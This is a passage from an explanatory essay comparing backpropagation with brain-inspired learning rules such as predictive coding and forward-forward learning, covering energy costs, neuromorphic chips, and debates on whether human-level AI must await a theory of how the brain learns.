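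Mohammadi and Ororbia (2026), in *Error Highways*, objected that skip connections can carry a copy of the input almost to the end, so a network may score well while its middle layers learn very little. In a 64-layer network of this kind, they found that the error took thousands of settling steps to reach the early layers. They replaced the skip connections with "error highways", which send the output error straight to the hidden layers through fixed random weights. Nøkland had used a similar method, but error highways send the error at every step of settling.

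*Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding* (2026) compares backpropagation with ordinary predictive coding and with a variant based on a method for constrained optimisation, using harder images and a standard 18-layer convolutional network, ResNet-18. The last column of the table gives the result with highways for the first four rows and with this variant for the last two.

| Task and depth | Backpropagation | Ordinary predictive coding | Modified predictive coding |
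|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4 layers | 98.0% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Digits, 16 layers | 97.7% | 35.5% | 96.4% |
| Digits, 128 layers | 95.0% | 12.8% | 95.8% |
| Clothing, 128 layers | 85.6% | 12.4% | 82.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.4% | 55.9% | 74.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 44.9% | 12.0% | 19.7% |

In the third row, predictive coding slightly beats backpropagation, but backpropagation also performs poorly in very deep networks without skip connections. All three methods scored higher with 4 layers than any of them did with 128, because the digit task doesn't require such a deep network. The experiment therefore shows that errors can reach every layer, but not whether predictive coding can make good use of depth.

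The last two rows are less encouraging. Tiny ImageNet has only 200 categories, and even the improved variant got less than half as many pictures right as backpropagation did. In 2026 Mohammadi and Ororbia wrote that predictive coding had "still failed to scale methodically". Ororbia and colleagues had written in 2024 that it performed on par with backpropagation at training complex networks, which may be true of particular cases but is too generous as a general description.

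### Why errors fade and settling takes so long

When a predictive coding network starts to settle, each hidden neuron matches the prediction it receives, so the only error is at the output. That error moves back one layer per step and is multiplied each time by the step size, which has to be small to keep the network stable. With a step size of 0.1, and ignoring the weights, the first correction to reach the earliest hidden layer is a thousandth of the output error in a 4-layer network and a millionth of a billionth in a 16-layer network.

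More steps let the signal build up, but it can still fade in a fully settled network because the error is multiplied by the connecting weights at every layer, as in backpropagation. If each layer passes on 80 per cent, about a tenth remains after ten layers and almost nothing after a hundred. Highways avoid both kinds of loss, and they don't have to reach every layer. In a 32-layer network, accuracy was 95.6 per cent with a highway to each hidden layer and 93.1 per cent with one to every fourth. With one to every tenth, it fell to 84.0 per cent and varied widely between runs.

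Deep networks also settle slowly because their activity has to move much further in some directions than in others. The network is like a ball descending a long, narrow valley in small jumps, where the steep sides limit the size of each jump and the floor slopes only gently. If the steepest direction curves 1,000 times as sharply as the shallowest, each step at the best fixed step size covers only 0.2 per cent of the remaining distance along the floor, so covering 99 per cent of the whole distance takes about 2,300 steps. Innocenti and colleagues found in 2025 that this imbalance grows with depth and worsens during training. Their rescaling did not remove the imbalance, but it seems to start the network much closer to where it will settle.

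When a network does settle fully, predictive coding can come very close to backpropagation. Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026), in *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*, studied the total squared error that remains after settling. In a linear network with one hidden layer and one output, it is

settled energy = loss / (1 + sum of squared output weights)

In the three-neuron chain, the loss is 0.5 and the second weight is 2, so the settled energy is 0.5/(1 + 2²), or 0.1. Because the second weight also appears in the denominator, the rule changes it more, relative to the first weight, than backpropagation would. With suitable scaling, the denominator approaches 1 as a network gets wider, so the two methods' weight changes converge. For deep linear networks with skip connections, the remaining difference is roughly proportional to depth divided by width.

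The agreement also held in nonlinear networks, including a 10-layer convolutional network shown ImageNet pictures and a small transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. However, each run lasted only 100 training steps, and the deepest networks needed up to 100,000 settling steps per training step. The experiment compared directions of change and did not train any network to a useful accuracy.

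Those settling steps are slow on a graphics processor, the chip on which most AI runs. Innocenti and colleagues cite an estimate that predictive coding matches backpropagation for speed when it takes about as many settling steps as the network has layers. By that estimate, the ResNet-18 experiment, which used 96 steps for 18 layers, was about five times slower than backpropagation. Once a network has settled, all its layers can in principle change their weights at once, whereas backpropagation has to work through them in order. On today's chips, though, this saves much less time than the settling takes.

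### Equilibrium propagation and forward-forward learning

Equilibrium propagation also has to settle, once freely and once with the output pulled gently toward the target. Ororbia and colleagues report that its original form generally fails on complex tasks. A large part of the trouble came from error introduced by the pull. In the earlier example, a pull of strength 0.1 gave a change of 0.353 for the first weight, whereas the exact gradient gives 0.400. If the network settles a third time with the output pushed equally gently away from the target, comparing the pulled and pushed states gives 0.407, because most of the error cancels.

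In 2021 Axel Laborieux and colleagues trained a convolutional network with a pull in one direction, and it got 14 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures right, barely better than guessing. With pulls in both directions it got 88.3 per cent, close to the result with backpropagation through time. The second pull adds a phase that a brain would also have to coordinate.

Forward-forward learning, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, needs neither a backward pass nor settling. Each layer sees real examples, such as a picture with its correct label, and false ones, such as the same picture with a wrong label. It learns to respond strongly to the first kind and weakly to the second. If G is the layer's "goodness", often the sum of its squared activities, and θ is a threshold, the layer minimises

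loss = −log σ(G for real example − θ) − log σ(θ − G for false example)

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Hinton reported an error of 1.36 per cent on the digits, about the same as for similar networks with backpropagation. On harder tasks and in deeper networks, a gap has persisted.

Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, offer two explanations. In forward-forward learning, all the layers learn at once, so each has to adapt to inputs that the layer below keeps changing. Backpropagation also changes every layer at once, but all its changes serve one objective. In forward-forward learning, no layer adjusts to suit the next, and the error can stop falling before it reaches its minimum. They also argue that activity patterns for different inputs grow more alike with depth. In the extreme case, a late layer would respond to a cat and a lorry in the same way, and no later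 layer could tell them apart. The forward-forward objective does little to prevent this because it only trains each layer to distinguish real examples from false ones, whereas backpropagation sends each layer information about what kind of mistake the network made.

The second explanation fits related work, in which local objectives that use all the category labels often do better. The mathematics is less conclusive. The convergence proofs apply to weights that stay near their starting values, and they set an upper limit on the leftover error without proving that any error must remain. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which the error did level off. Other researchers have extended a modified version of the method to 17-layer convolutional networks, so its limits are not fixed.

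### Training language models without gradients

Perturbation has had an unexpected revival in language models. The earlier calculations suggest that it should be hopeless for a network with billions of weights. Yet in 2023 Sadhika Malladi and colleagues adapted existing language models to new tasks using only forward passes. Their method, MeZO, adds a small random change to every weight at once, runs the model, reverses the change and runs it again:

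Δw = −η × [L(w + εz) − L(w − εz)] / (2ε) × z

Here z is a list of random numbers, one for each weight, and ε is the size of the disturbance. The only learning signal that has to reach the weights is a single broadcast value, the difference between two losses. On many tasks the method performed about as well as backpropagation, though it needed far more steps. It used less memory because it does not store each layer's activity for a backward pass. On one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, it could adapt a model with 30 billion weights, compared with 2.7 billion for backpropagation.

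The method works because backpropagation has already trained the model. The remaining adjustments seem to lie in relatively few effective directions, so most of the billions of weights add little noise that matters. This supports the idea that a task's difficulty depends on more than the number of neurons. It is much weaker evidence about learning from scratch. In 2025, Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues trained a recurrent language model from scratch with random perturbations, but it was tiny by current standards.

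As with node perturbation, a brain could not repeat the same moment to compare the two results. The computer also regenerates the same random numbers for the second run, whereas each synapse in a brain would have to store how it had varied.

### The energy cost of moving data

Accuracy gives engineers little reason to give up backpropagation, so the practical case for local rules is mainly about energy. A conventional computer keeps its memory apart from its processor, and moving a number between them takes much more energy than doing arithmetic with it. In 2014 the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz reported that, on an older generation of chips, multiplying two 32-bit numbers typically used about 4 picojoules and fetching one from main memory used about 640. At those rates, fetching every weight in a billion-weight network once would use 0.64 joules, and multiplying each weight once would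 use 0.004 joules.

Graphics processors reduce this energy use by fetching a weight once and using it on many examples. With 128 examples at a time, the energy for fetching falls to 0.005 joules per example, about the same as for the arithmetic. This suits backpropagation on a large stored dataset, but a robot or hearing aid that learns from each experience as it happens has only one example at a time, so it can't share a fetch across examples.

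Neuromorphic chips, which imitate some features of the nervous system, place small amounts of memory beside the circuits that act as neurons. Many also communicate by spikes, so a circuit does little when it receives no spikes. A local learning rule suits this design better than backpropagation, which has to bring in errors from elsewhere. Ororbia and colleagues add that sending signals both ways through the same connection may be hard on some of these chips.

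von Hünerbein and colleagues note that artificial networks use several orders of magnitude more energy than brains, and attribute much of the difference to transport that nonlocal operations make necessary. They see learning rules based on dendrites as especially promising for neuromorphic chips. That is reasonable, but learning accounts for only part of the transport. A finished network still has to fetch its weights every time someone uses it, so a local rule on an ordinary processor would save little.

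### Learning on real chips

Some chips have learned to solve small problems using learning rules that run on the chip itself. Intel's Loihi, introduced in 2018, has about 130,000 artificial neurons and lets users program local learning rules based on spike timing. In 2020 Nabil Imam and Thomas Cleland used it to learn ten odours from recordings of 72 chemical sensors. Their network learned each odour from one presentation and could recognise it when other smells interfered. The network imitates the olfactory bulb and did not have to assign credit through many layers.

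ReckOn, a chip that Charlotte Frenkel and Giacomo Indiveri presented in 2022, comes closer to addressing the problem of credit assignment. It uses a modified form of e-prop, so it can learn from outcomes that arrive seconds after the input. It learned to recognise gestures and spoken keywords, and to choose a direction from earlier cues in a simple navigation task. Training used less than 150 microwatts and added 0.8 per cent to the memory the chip needed. At that power, an hour of training takes about half a joule, which a 300-watt graphics processor would use in under two milliseconds. This comparison overstates ReckOn's advantage, because the chip has only a few hundred neurons and could not do the graphics processor's work.

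Neuromorphic hardware makes local rules attractive, but it can also run backpropagation. Alpha Renner and colleagues built a three-layer network that learned the handwritten digits by backpropagation entirely on the Loihi chip, with about 96 per cent accuracy. They did this by controlling when groups of neurons could pass signals on.

Analog circuits could avoid the computation that settling requires, because a physical circuit settles by itself when voltage is applied. In 2024 Sam Dillavou and colleagues described a network of transistors that adjusts itself by comparing a free state with one nudged towards the answer, much as in equilibrium propagation. It learned XOR and some simple curves without a computer. Once trained, it performed a task in microseconds, using picojoules per transistor. Innocenti and colleagues expect the largest savings for predictive coding to come from such hardware,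 but consider it an open question whether anyone can make it work.

### Spiking language models

Some brain-like language models were trained with conventional methods, so their size doesn't show that local learning works at a large scale. In 2023 Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues presented SpikeGPT, a language model with up to 216 million weights whose neurons communicate by spikes. They trained it with backpropagation, using a smooth substitute for the undefined slope of a spike. SpikingBrain, which a Chinese group released in 2025, has versions with 7 billion and 76 billion weights. Its developers took a model already trained by ordinary methods, converted it, and retrained it on graphics processors.

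The neurons in these models communicate in a way modeled on the brain, but the models do not learn in a way modeled on the brain, so they provide no evidence that a local rule can train a language model. If most of their neurons are silent at any moment, a suitable chip could run them using little energy.

### What a failure to scale means for the brain

Bartunov and colleagues considered the objection that results like theirs are weak evidence about the brain. A plain network lacks the brain's inherited wiring and many of its forms of plasticity, so it might fail for that reason and not because of its learning rule. They replied that people master complex tasks for which evolution could not have prepared them, so the brain probably has a powerful, general way of learning. A rule meant to explain this ability, they argued, should eventually succeed on hard tasks too.

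However, an early failure does not show that a learning rule cannot work. The two remedies that let predictive coding train 128-layer networks did not change its rule for updating the weights. Backpropagation also trained very deep networks poorly until engineers found better starting weights and added skip connections.

Networks that deep are also less relevant to the brain than to engineering. People recognise an object within a fraction of a second, which leaves time for perhaps ten or twenty stages of neurons. The poor results with ResNet-18 are therefore more worrying for predictive coding as a theory of the cortex than its collapse at 128 layers. Slow settling is also more worrying than that collapse. If each step took a millisecond in the brain, 96 steps would take about a tenth of a second, which is plausible, but 100,000 would take 100 seconds.

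Predictive coding matches backpropagation in networks that are much wider than they are deep, and Innocenti and colleagues point out that the brain has this shape. They cite the six layers of the cortex and the 5,000 to 10,000 synapses on each neuron. But the six layers are not successive stages of processing, so they don't measure depth. The brain is probably still much wider than it is deep, because each cortical area contains millions of neurons and a signal passes through far fewer areas than that.

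Success in a machine is also limited evidence of how neurons learn. *Local learning is all you need* (Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig, 2026) trained predictive networks on unlabelled videos and blocked teaching signals from passing between levels. It then compared each network's responses to 515 photographs with functional MRI recordings from people who had seen the same pictures. In 7 of 14 comparisons across the visual cortex, the main network resembled the brain significantly more than two standard vision networks did, and it was never significantly worse. This is a large improvement on earlier predictive coding models.

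But versions of the same network that used backpropagation across all levels also matched the brain well. Two versions closer to classic predictive coding, which explicitly subtract the prediction from the input, did worse than the standard networks in 21 of 28 comparisons. A network can therefore develop brain-like responses without sending errors between levels, but this doesn't show that the brain learns this way, because networks with different learning rules developed similar responses.

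## Whether brain-like AI must wait for a theory of neural learning

People use the phrase "brain-like AI" for at least three aims. An engineer may borrow an idea from neuroscience, such as a pattern of wiring, because it makes a machine work better. A company may want a machine that matches human abilities, whether or not it resembles a brain. A neuroscientist may want a machine that works as the brain does, so that experiments on it reveal something about people.

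Borrowing does not require a theory of neural learning, because one useful fact may be enough. A machine that learns as the brain does obviously has to wait until someone knows how the brain learns. The dispute is about machines that match human abilities, and the argument that they must wait too has three premises:

1. The brain's abilities come from its learning algorithm.
2. A machine needs that algorithm, or one as good, to have the same abilities.
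3. Nobody knows such an algorithm.

If all three are true, human-level AI cannot arrive until someone discovers the brain's algorithm or invents one that works as well, and the many years already spent searching for the brain's learning rules suggest that this will take a long time.

### Inborn wiring

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, argued that animals owe most of their behaviour to their genes. A spider can hunt from birth, and a colt can walk within hours. Each species of deer mouse digs its own kind of burrow, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Natural selection favours innate ability because a species that begins life at 98 per cent of its adult performance will usually outcompete one that begins at 50 per cent and needs a month of practice.

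The human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. It has about 3 billion letters, which can hold about 6 billion bits, less than a gigabyte. Picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so listing 100 trillion connections would take 3,700 trillion bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain. Zador calls this compression the genomic bottleneck, and thinks it may help animals because compact rules are more likely than a detailed list to suit new situations.

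Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, draws a different conclusion from the same small genome. His *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random connections. Few genetic changes separate people from chimpanzees, yet people invented farming, science and computers, for which evolution could not have prepared them. Part of his view is supported by a experiment that Mriganka Sur's laboratory reported in 2000. After surgeons redirected input from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, cells there came to respond to the orientation of lines, much as cells in the visual cortex do. Their layout was less orderly than in a normal visual cortex, so inborn differences between areas seem to matter too.

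The size of the genome cannot settle this disagreement, because 6 billion bits can hold both a learning algorithm and many wiring rules. Zador is clearly right about spiders, but he also says that people spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. Companies mostly want AI for skills such as programming, which are too recent to be inborn. Inborn wiring probably makes these skills easier to learn, but people still have to learn them.

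### Built-in rewards

Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research and used to work on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, thinks evolution may have contributed most by shaping what the brain tries to learn. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that AI researchers had neglected loss functions. A language model is first trained with one simple loss, which measures how badly it predicted the next word. Evolution may have given the brain many losses and rewards, for different areas and different stages of childhood.

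Marblestone bases much of this on a theory by Byrnes, which divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed at birth and supplies the rewards.

A fear of spiders shows how fixed circuits could attach rewards to learned ideas. Suppose a crude detector in the steering subsystem makes a child flinch when something small and dark moves quickly towards her body. Another group of neurons learns to predict the flinch from whatever the cortex is representing. Once the cortex has learned what a spider is, those neurons can also respond to the word "spider". The child then dislikes hearing that there is a spider on her back, even though no gene refers to the word.

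Such a system would take up little of the genome. Patel compares each reward to a line of computer code. A thousand lines of 50 characters would fill 50,000 bytes, less than a ten-thousandth of the genome's capacity.

The evidence for Byrnes's theory is suggestive but indirect. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. The theory predicts this, but these regions also control hunger, hormones and breathing, which may need many cell types anyway. Songbirds provide better evidence that rewards can depend on something learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song, and its dopamine neurons then respond to how closely each note it sings matches the memory. Marblestone acknowledges that the theory's details are far from validated.

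If Marblestone is right, the brain's abilities depend on its rewards as well as its learning algorithm. But this would not necessarily bring human-level AI any closer, because nobody has a list of those rewards either. Engineers would benefit only if they could do without the missing rewards or invent substitutes. Marblestone thinks they sometimes can, since language models have learned language without the social instincts that help children learn it.

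### What backpropagation has achieved

Under the argument for delay, AI could use a different learning algorithm from the brain's, provided that it is as good. If backpropagation meets that standard, engineers have had a suitable algorithm since the 1980s.

In 2019, Zador wrote that AI could not approach a four-year-old's language, reasoning or common sense, and that scaling up existing methods alone seemed unlikely to produce even a mouse's intelligence. His prediction about animals is still hard to test, because language models do not build nests or stalk prey. His assessment of language is out of date, largely because of scaling. Today's language models learn by backpropagation and use the transformer, an architecture that, according to Marblestone, takes little from the brain.

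AI models have improved greatly without anyone discovering the brain's learning rule. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. For GPT-4, released in March 2023, the figure was about 3.5 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

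Zador anticipated the objection that aeroplanes fly well without working like birds. He replied that a plane can't dive into water to catch a fish, and that people want AI with such a particular set of abilities that only a brain-like machine could have them all. That may be true if the machine must match every human ability. But a machine could do most intellectual work while lacking some of those abilities, just as planes are useful without catching fish.

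Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation, suggested in 2023 that it might be a better learning algorithm than the brain's. GPT-4 seemed to know far more than any one person, even though he guessed that it had at most about a trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion. OpenAI had not published the model's size.

Hinton's comparison makes most sense when we also consider how much experience each system gets. A person who lives to 70 has about 2.2 billion seconds of experience, or one second for every 45,000 synapses. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or about 37 for each of its 405 billion weights. Backpropagation may be better at storing a lot of experience in relatively few connections, while the brain may be better at using many connections to learn from little experience.

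### How much data a child needs

Language models need far more text than children do to learn language, which is some of the best evidence that the models lack something. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. Llama 3 was trained on about 100,000 times as much text.

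Zador made a similar comparison using labelled examples. One system for answering questions about pictures had learned from more than 10 million question-answer pairs. A child would have to ask a question roughly every three seconds, day and night, for a year to get that many. This version of the argument is much weaker now because language models learn mostly from unlabelled text, though they need far more examples than that system did.

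However, a child and a language model learn different things. The model picks up facts from law, chemistry and thousands of other subjects, often in dozens of languages. The child also inherits the results of evolution. Zador argues that training an artificial network has to do the work of both evolution and childhood, so comparing it with childhood alone is unfair. But inheritance can explain only so much, because Llama 3's weights take up about a thousand times as much space as the human genome.

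Children also learn from much more than words. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, during which the eyes have sent the brain about 2 million bytes a second. That comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model. LeCun concludes that text alone cannot teach a machine enough about the world. His estimate also suggests that children, too, learn from a large amount of data. But much of what the eyes send is repetitive, and blind children learn to speak well without sight.

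People learn from less data than AI models do, but nobody has shown that a difference in learning algorithms is the cause. Built-in rewards, inherited wiring or richer senses could each explain part of the gap. Needing more data also limits AI only where data are scarce, since a company that can obtain a trillion words doesn't need its model to learn from a hundred million.

### Learning without forgetting

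People can keep learning new things without losing most of what they know. This is difficult for artificial networks because different tasks use the same weights. Suppose a network multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Both weights are 1, so when both inputs are 1 the output is 2, which is correct for the original task. In a new task, the first input is 1, the second is 0, and the output should be 0. Backpropagation reduces the first weight to 0, and the output on the original task falls from 2 to 1. Weights of 0 and 2 would work for both tasks, and the network would learn them if its training alternated between the tasks.

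Engineers usually keep a model from forgetting what it has learned by mixing old examples with new ones, which is slow and expensive for a large model. Marblestone says no current AI learns fully continuously, because a model's stored knowledge stays fixed after training.

In the comments on *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), a reader proposed a workaround in which a million copies of a model each gather a week's experience, about 19,000 years in total, and the next model trains on it. Byrnes doubts this would work for long. He expects the models to make mistakes, train on them, and become confident in wrong ideas that lead to more mistakes.

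For example, suppose a model answers a question with A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. If it trained on a large, fair sample of its own answers, these percentages would not change. But engineers often make models favour their most likely answers. With a common setting that squares the odds, the model would answer A 69 per cent of the time. After three rounds of generating answers this way and training on them, it would answer A 96 per cent of the time, whether or not A was right.

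Another reader replied that agents doing real work could run experiments and check their results, so they would not be training only on their own opinions. This works well in programming, where a test can show whether code runs correctly. Byrnes's objection is stronger in fields with no quick check, and he points out that mathematicians developed their subject without software to verify proofs. But he admits that he would not have expected language models to become as powerful as they have.

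### What LeCun's objection implies

LeCun does not believe that language models will reach human-level intelligence, but his view doesn't support waiting until neuroscientists understand the brain. Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, describes him as expecting that the first human-level systems may still use deep learning, though not language models. LeCun proposes a system that learns to predict, in abstract terms, what will happen next in the world, and he trains such systems with backpropagation. He wants to change what the network learns from and what it predicts, which doesn't require a new theory of synapses.

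Marblestone raises the related possibility that the cortex learns to predict any part of its input from any other part. Predicting any one of ten variables from any selection of the other nine involves 5,120 different problems, and a network trained only to predict the tenth from the first nine has learned one of them. When Patel asked whether engineers could train models to fill in many more kinds of gaps in their input, Marblestone agreed that this might be enough. If so, ordinary backpropagation could produce this ability.

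### What engineers have borrowed

Even if nobody knows an algorithm as good as the brain's, it is unclear how much anyone needs to know to build brain-like AI. Engineers have already gained a lot from partial knowledge of the brain.

Convolutional networks, which transformed computer vision, use a wiring pattern from neuroscience. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to features in one small part of the scene. Kunihiko Fukushima built a layered network on this plan in 1980, and LeCun trained a similar one with backpropagation in 1989. Connecting each unit to only a small patch of the image greatly reduces the number of weights. If every pixel in a 100 by 100 image connected to every unit in a layer of the same size, the network would need 100 million weights. With patches of 5 by 5 pixels, it would need about 250,000. If all units also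 shared the same weights, an idea that did not come from neuroscience, it would need 25.

Reinforcement learning took even less from the study of neurons. Sutton and Barto drew on experiments about how animals behave when rewards surprise them, and neuroscientists only later recognised the resulting equation in the activity of dopamine neurons. According to Zador, such methods underlie AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play the board game Go.

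DeepMind's 2013 system for playing Atari video games combined reinforcement learning with replay. It stored its recent experiences and trained on a random selection of them, rather than only on what had just happened on the screen. Marblestone calls this partly a digital echo of replay in the hippocampus. Neuroscience may have influenced the technique less than that suggests, because Long-Ji Lin had used it in 1992, before the best-known recordings of replay in sleeping rats. The random selection also differs from replay in the hippocampus, which often preserves the order of events.

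These cases show that a rough idea from neuroscience can be useful long before anyone understands the details. But engineers didn't borrow the brain's rule for changing synapses in any of them, and the rules researchers have proposed still perform worse than backpropagation on hard tasks. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how useful a partly understood learning rule would be. They also leave out ideas from neuroscience that engineers tried and abandoned.

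O'Reilly goes further and claims that the cortex's algorithm is already known and closely approximates backpropagation. His evidence is too thin to establish this. If he is right, though, AI already has a very similar algorithm, and something else must explain why children learn from so few words. That would favour Marblestone's emphasis on rewards or Zador's on wiring.

Byrnes disagrees that anyone has found the algorithm. He argues that a correct and complete theory of the cortex would let someone build a simulation that could do everything the cortex does, and that existing theories have produced only toy models. But he does not think engineers need every detail. Once someone understands the broad outline, he expects the rest to follow quickly from the 100,000 or so papers that neuroscientists have already written. According to Marblestone, the neuroscientist György Buzsáki thinks that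 terms taken from psychology and AI may not describe what the brain does, and that researchers should build a new vocabulary from the brain itself.

### Decades away, or sudden

Even if AI does need an undiscovered algorithm, the fact that nobody knows it does not tell us when someone will find it. Alexander makes this point with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for guessing how long something will last from how long it has lasted so far. If T years have passed since the last advance of a given size, then

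chance of still waiting after t more years = T / (T + t)

Alexander applies the rule to the transformer and modern deep learning, and concludes that there is a 25 per cent chance of an equally important advance within three to five years. The table extends his calculation to longer periods and adds the multilayer network of 1967, which he also lists as a landmark.

| Last comparable advance | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
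|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multilayer network, 1967 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

The rule that gives a one in four chance of a breakthrough within three years also gives a one in four chance of waiting more than 27. The answer depends even more on how big an advance AI needs, which the two sides dispute. Alexander thinks his estimates are, if anything, too slow, because AI has far more researchers than it used to and AI systems are starting to help them. But he also assumes that one advance would be enough.

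Alexander uses this argument against people who say that AI needs a new approach and conclude that its risks are far off. He thinks the best forecast comes from extending the progress of language models, which does not depend on a breakthrough. If that progress stalls, he expects laboratories to try the alternatives already available and carry on.

Byrnes's forecast depends on a sudden discovery. He compares the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Such a proof could be short and still take generations to find. He guesses that human-level AI will probably take 5 to 25 years. He expects the new approach to pass human ability within two years of starting to look relevant, after at most about 30 person-years of further work. He also thinks one gaming graphics card could be enough to train such a system. These guesses rest on his opinions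 about which computations the brain performs, and he does not defend the hardware estimate in the same essay.

Marblestone's tentative guess is around ten years. He finds it odd that the most capable AI looks so unlike the brain, but he doesn't claim that language models can't reach human-level intelligence.

Decades of work on the cortex have produced dozens of theories that contradict one another, which is some reason to expect the search for the brain's learning algorithm to continue for a long time. The argument that brain-like AI will be delayed needs this kind of evidence that the problem is hard, not just the fact that the algorithm is unknown.

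### Whether AI is speeding up neuroscience

AI could also shorten the wait by helping neuroscientists, as it already does in mapping the brain's connections. Marblestone thinks that new methods could reduce the cost of a mouse connectome to tens of millions of dollars, and that a concerted effort could make real progress within ten years. He adds that if transformative AI arrives in the next few years, the maps would come too late to have much influence on it.

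Other groups are training AI on recordings of brain activity. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in the method behind language models, hoping that predictions of brain activity will keep improving with more data. Neuroscientists disagree about whether a model that predicts the brain also explains it.

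York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a study that casts doubt on how closely vision models resemble the brain. Researchers usually test whether a model's features can predict how neurons respond to pictures. Kohitij Kar, Sabine Muzellec and their colleagues also tested the reverse, using 1,320 pictures of objects such as bears, chairs and planes. The models' features predicted the neurons' responses fairly well, but those responses predicted many of the features less well. The researchers found no such imbalance when they compared neurons from two brains. The models therefore seem to recognise objects partly in ways that the brain does not. However, the features that did match the brain were also better at predicting how people behave.

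This matters most to researchers who want a machine that works as the brain does, because a model can predict how neurons respond and still work differently inside. Responses to pictures also reveal little about learning. To help find the brain's learning rules, AI would need recordings of many synapses changing while an animal learns, and neuroscientists have very few such recordings.
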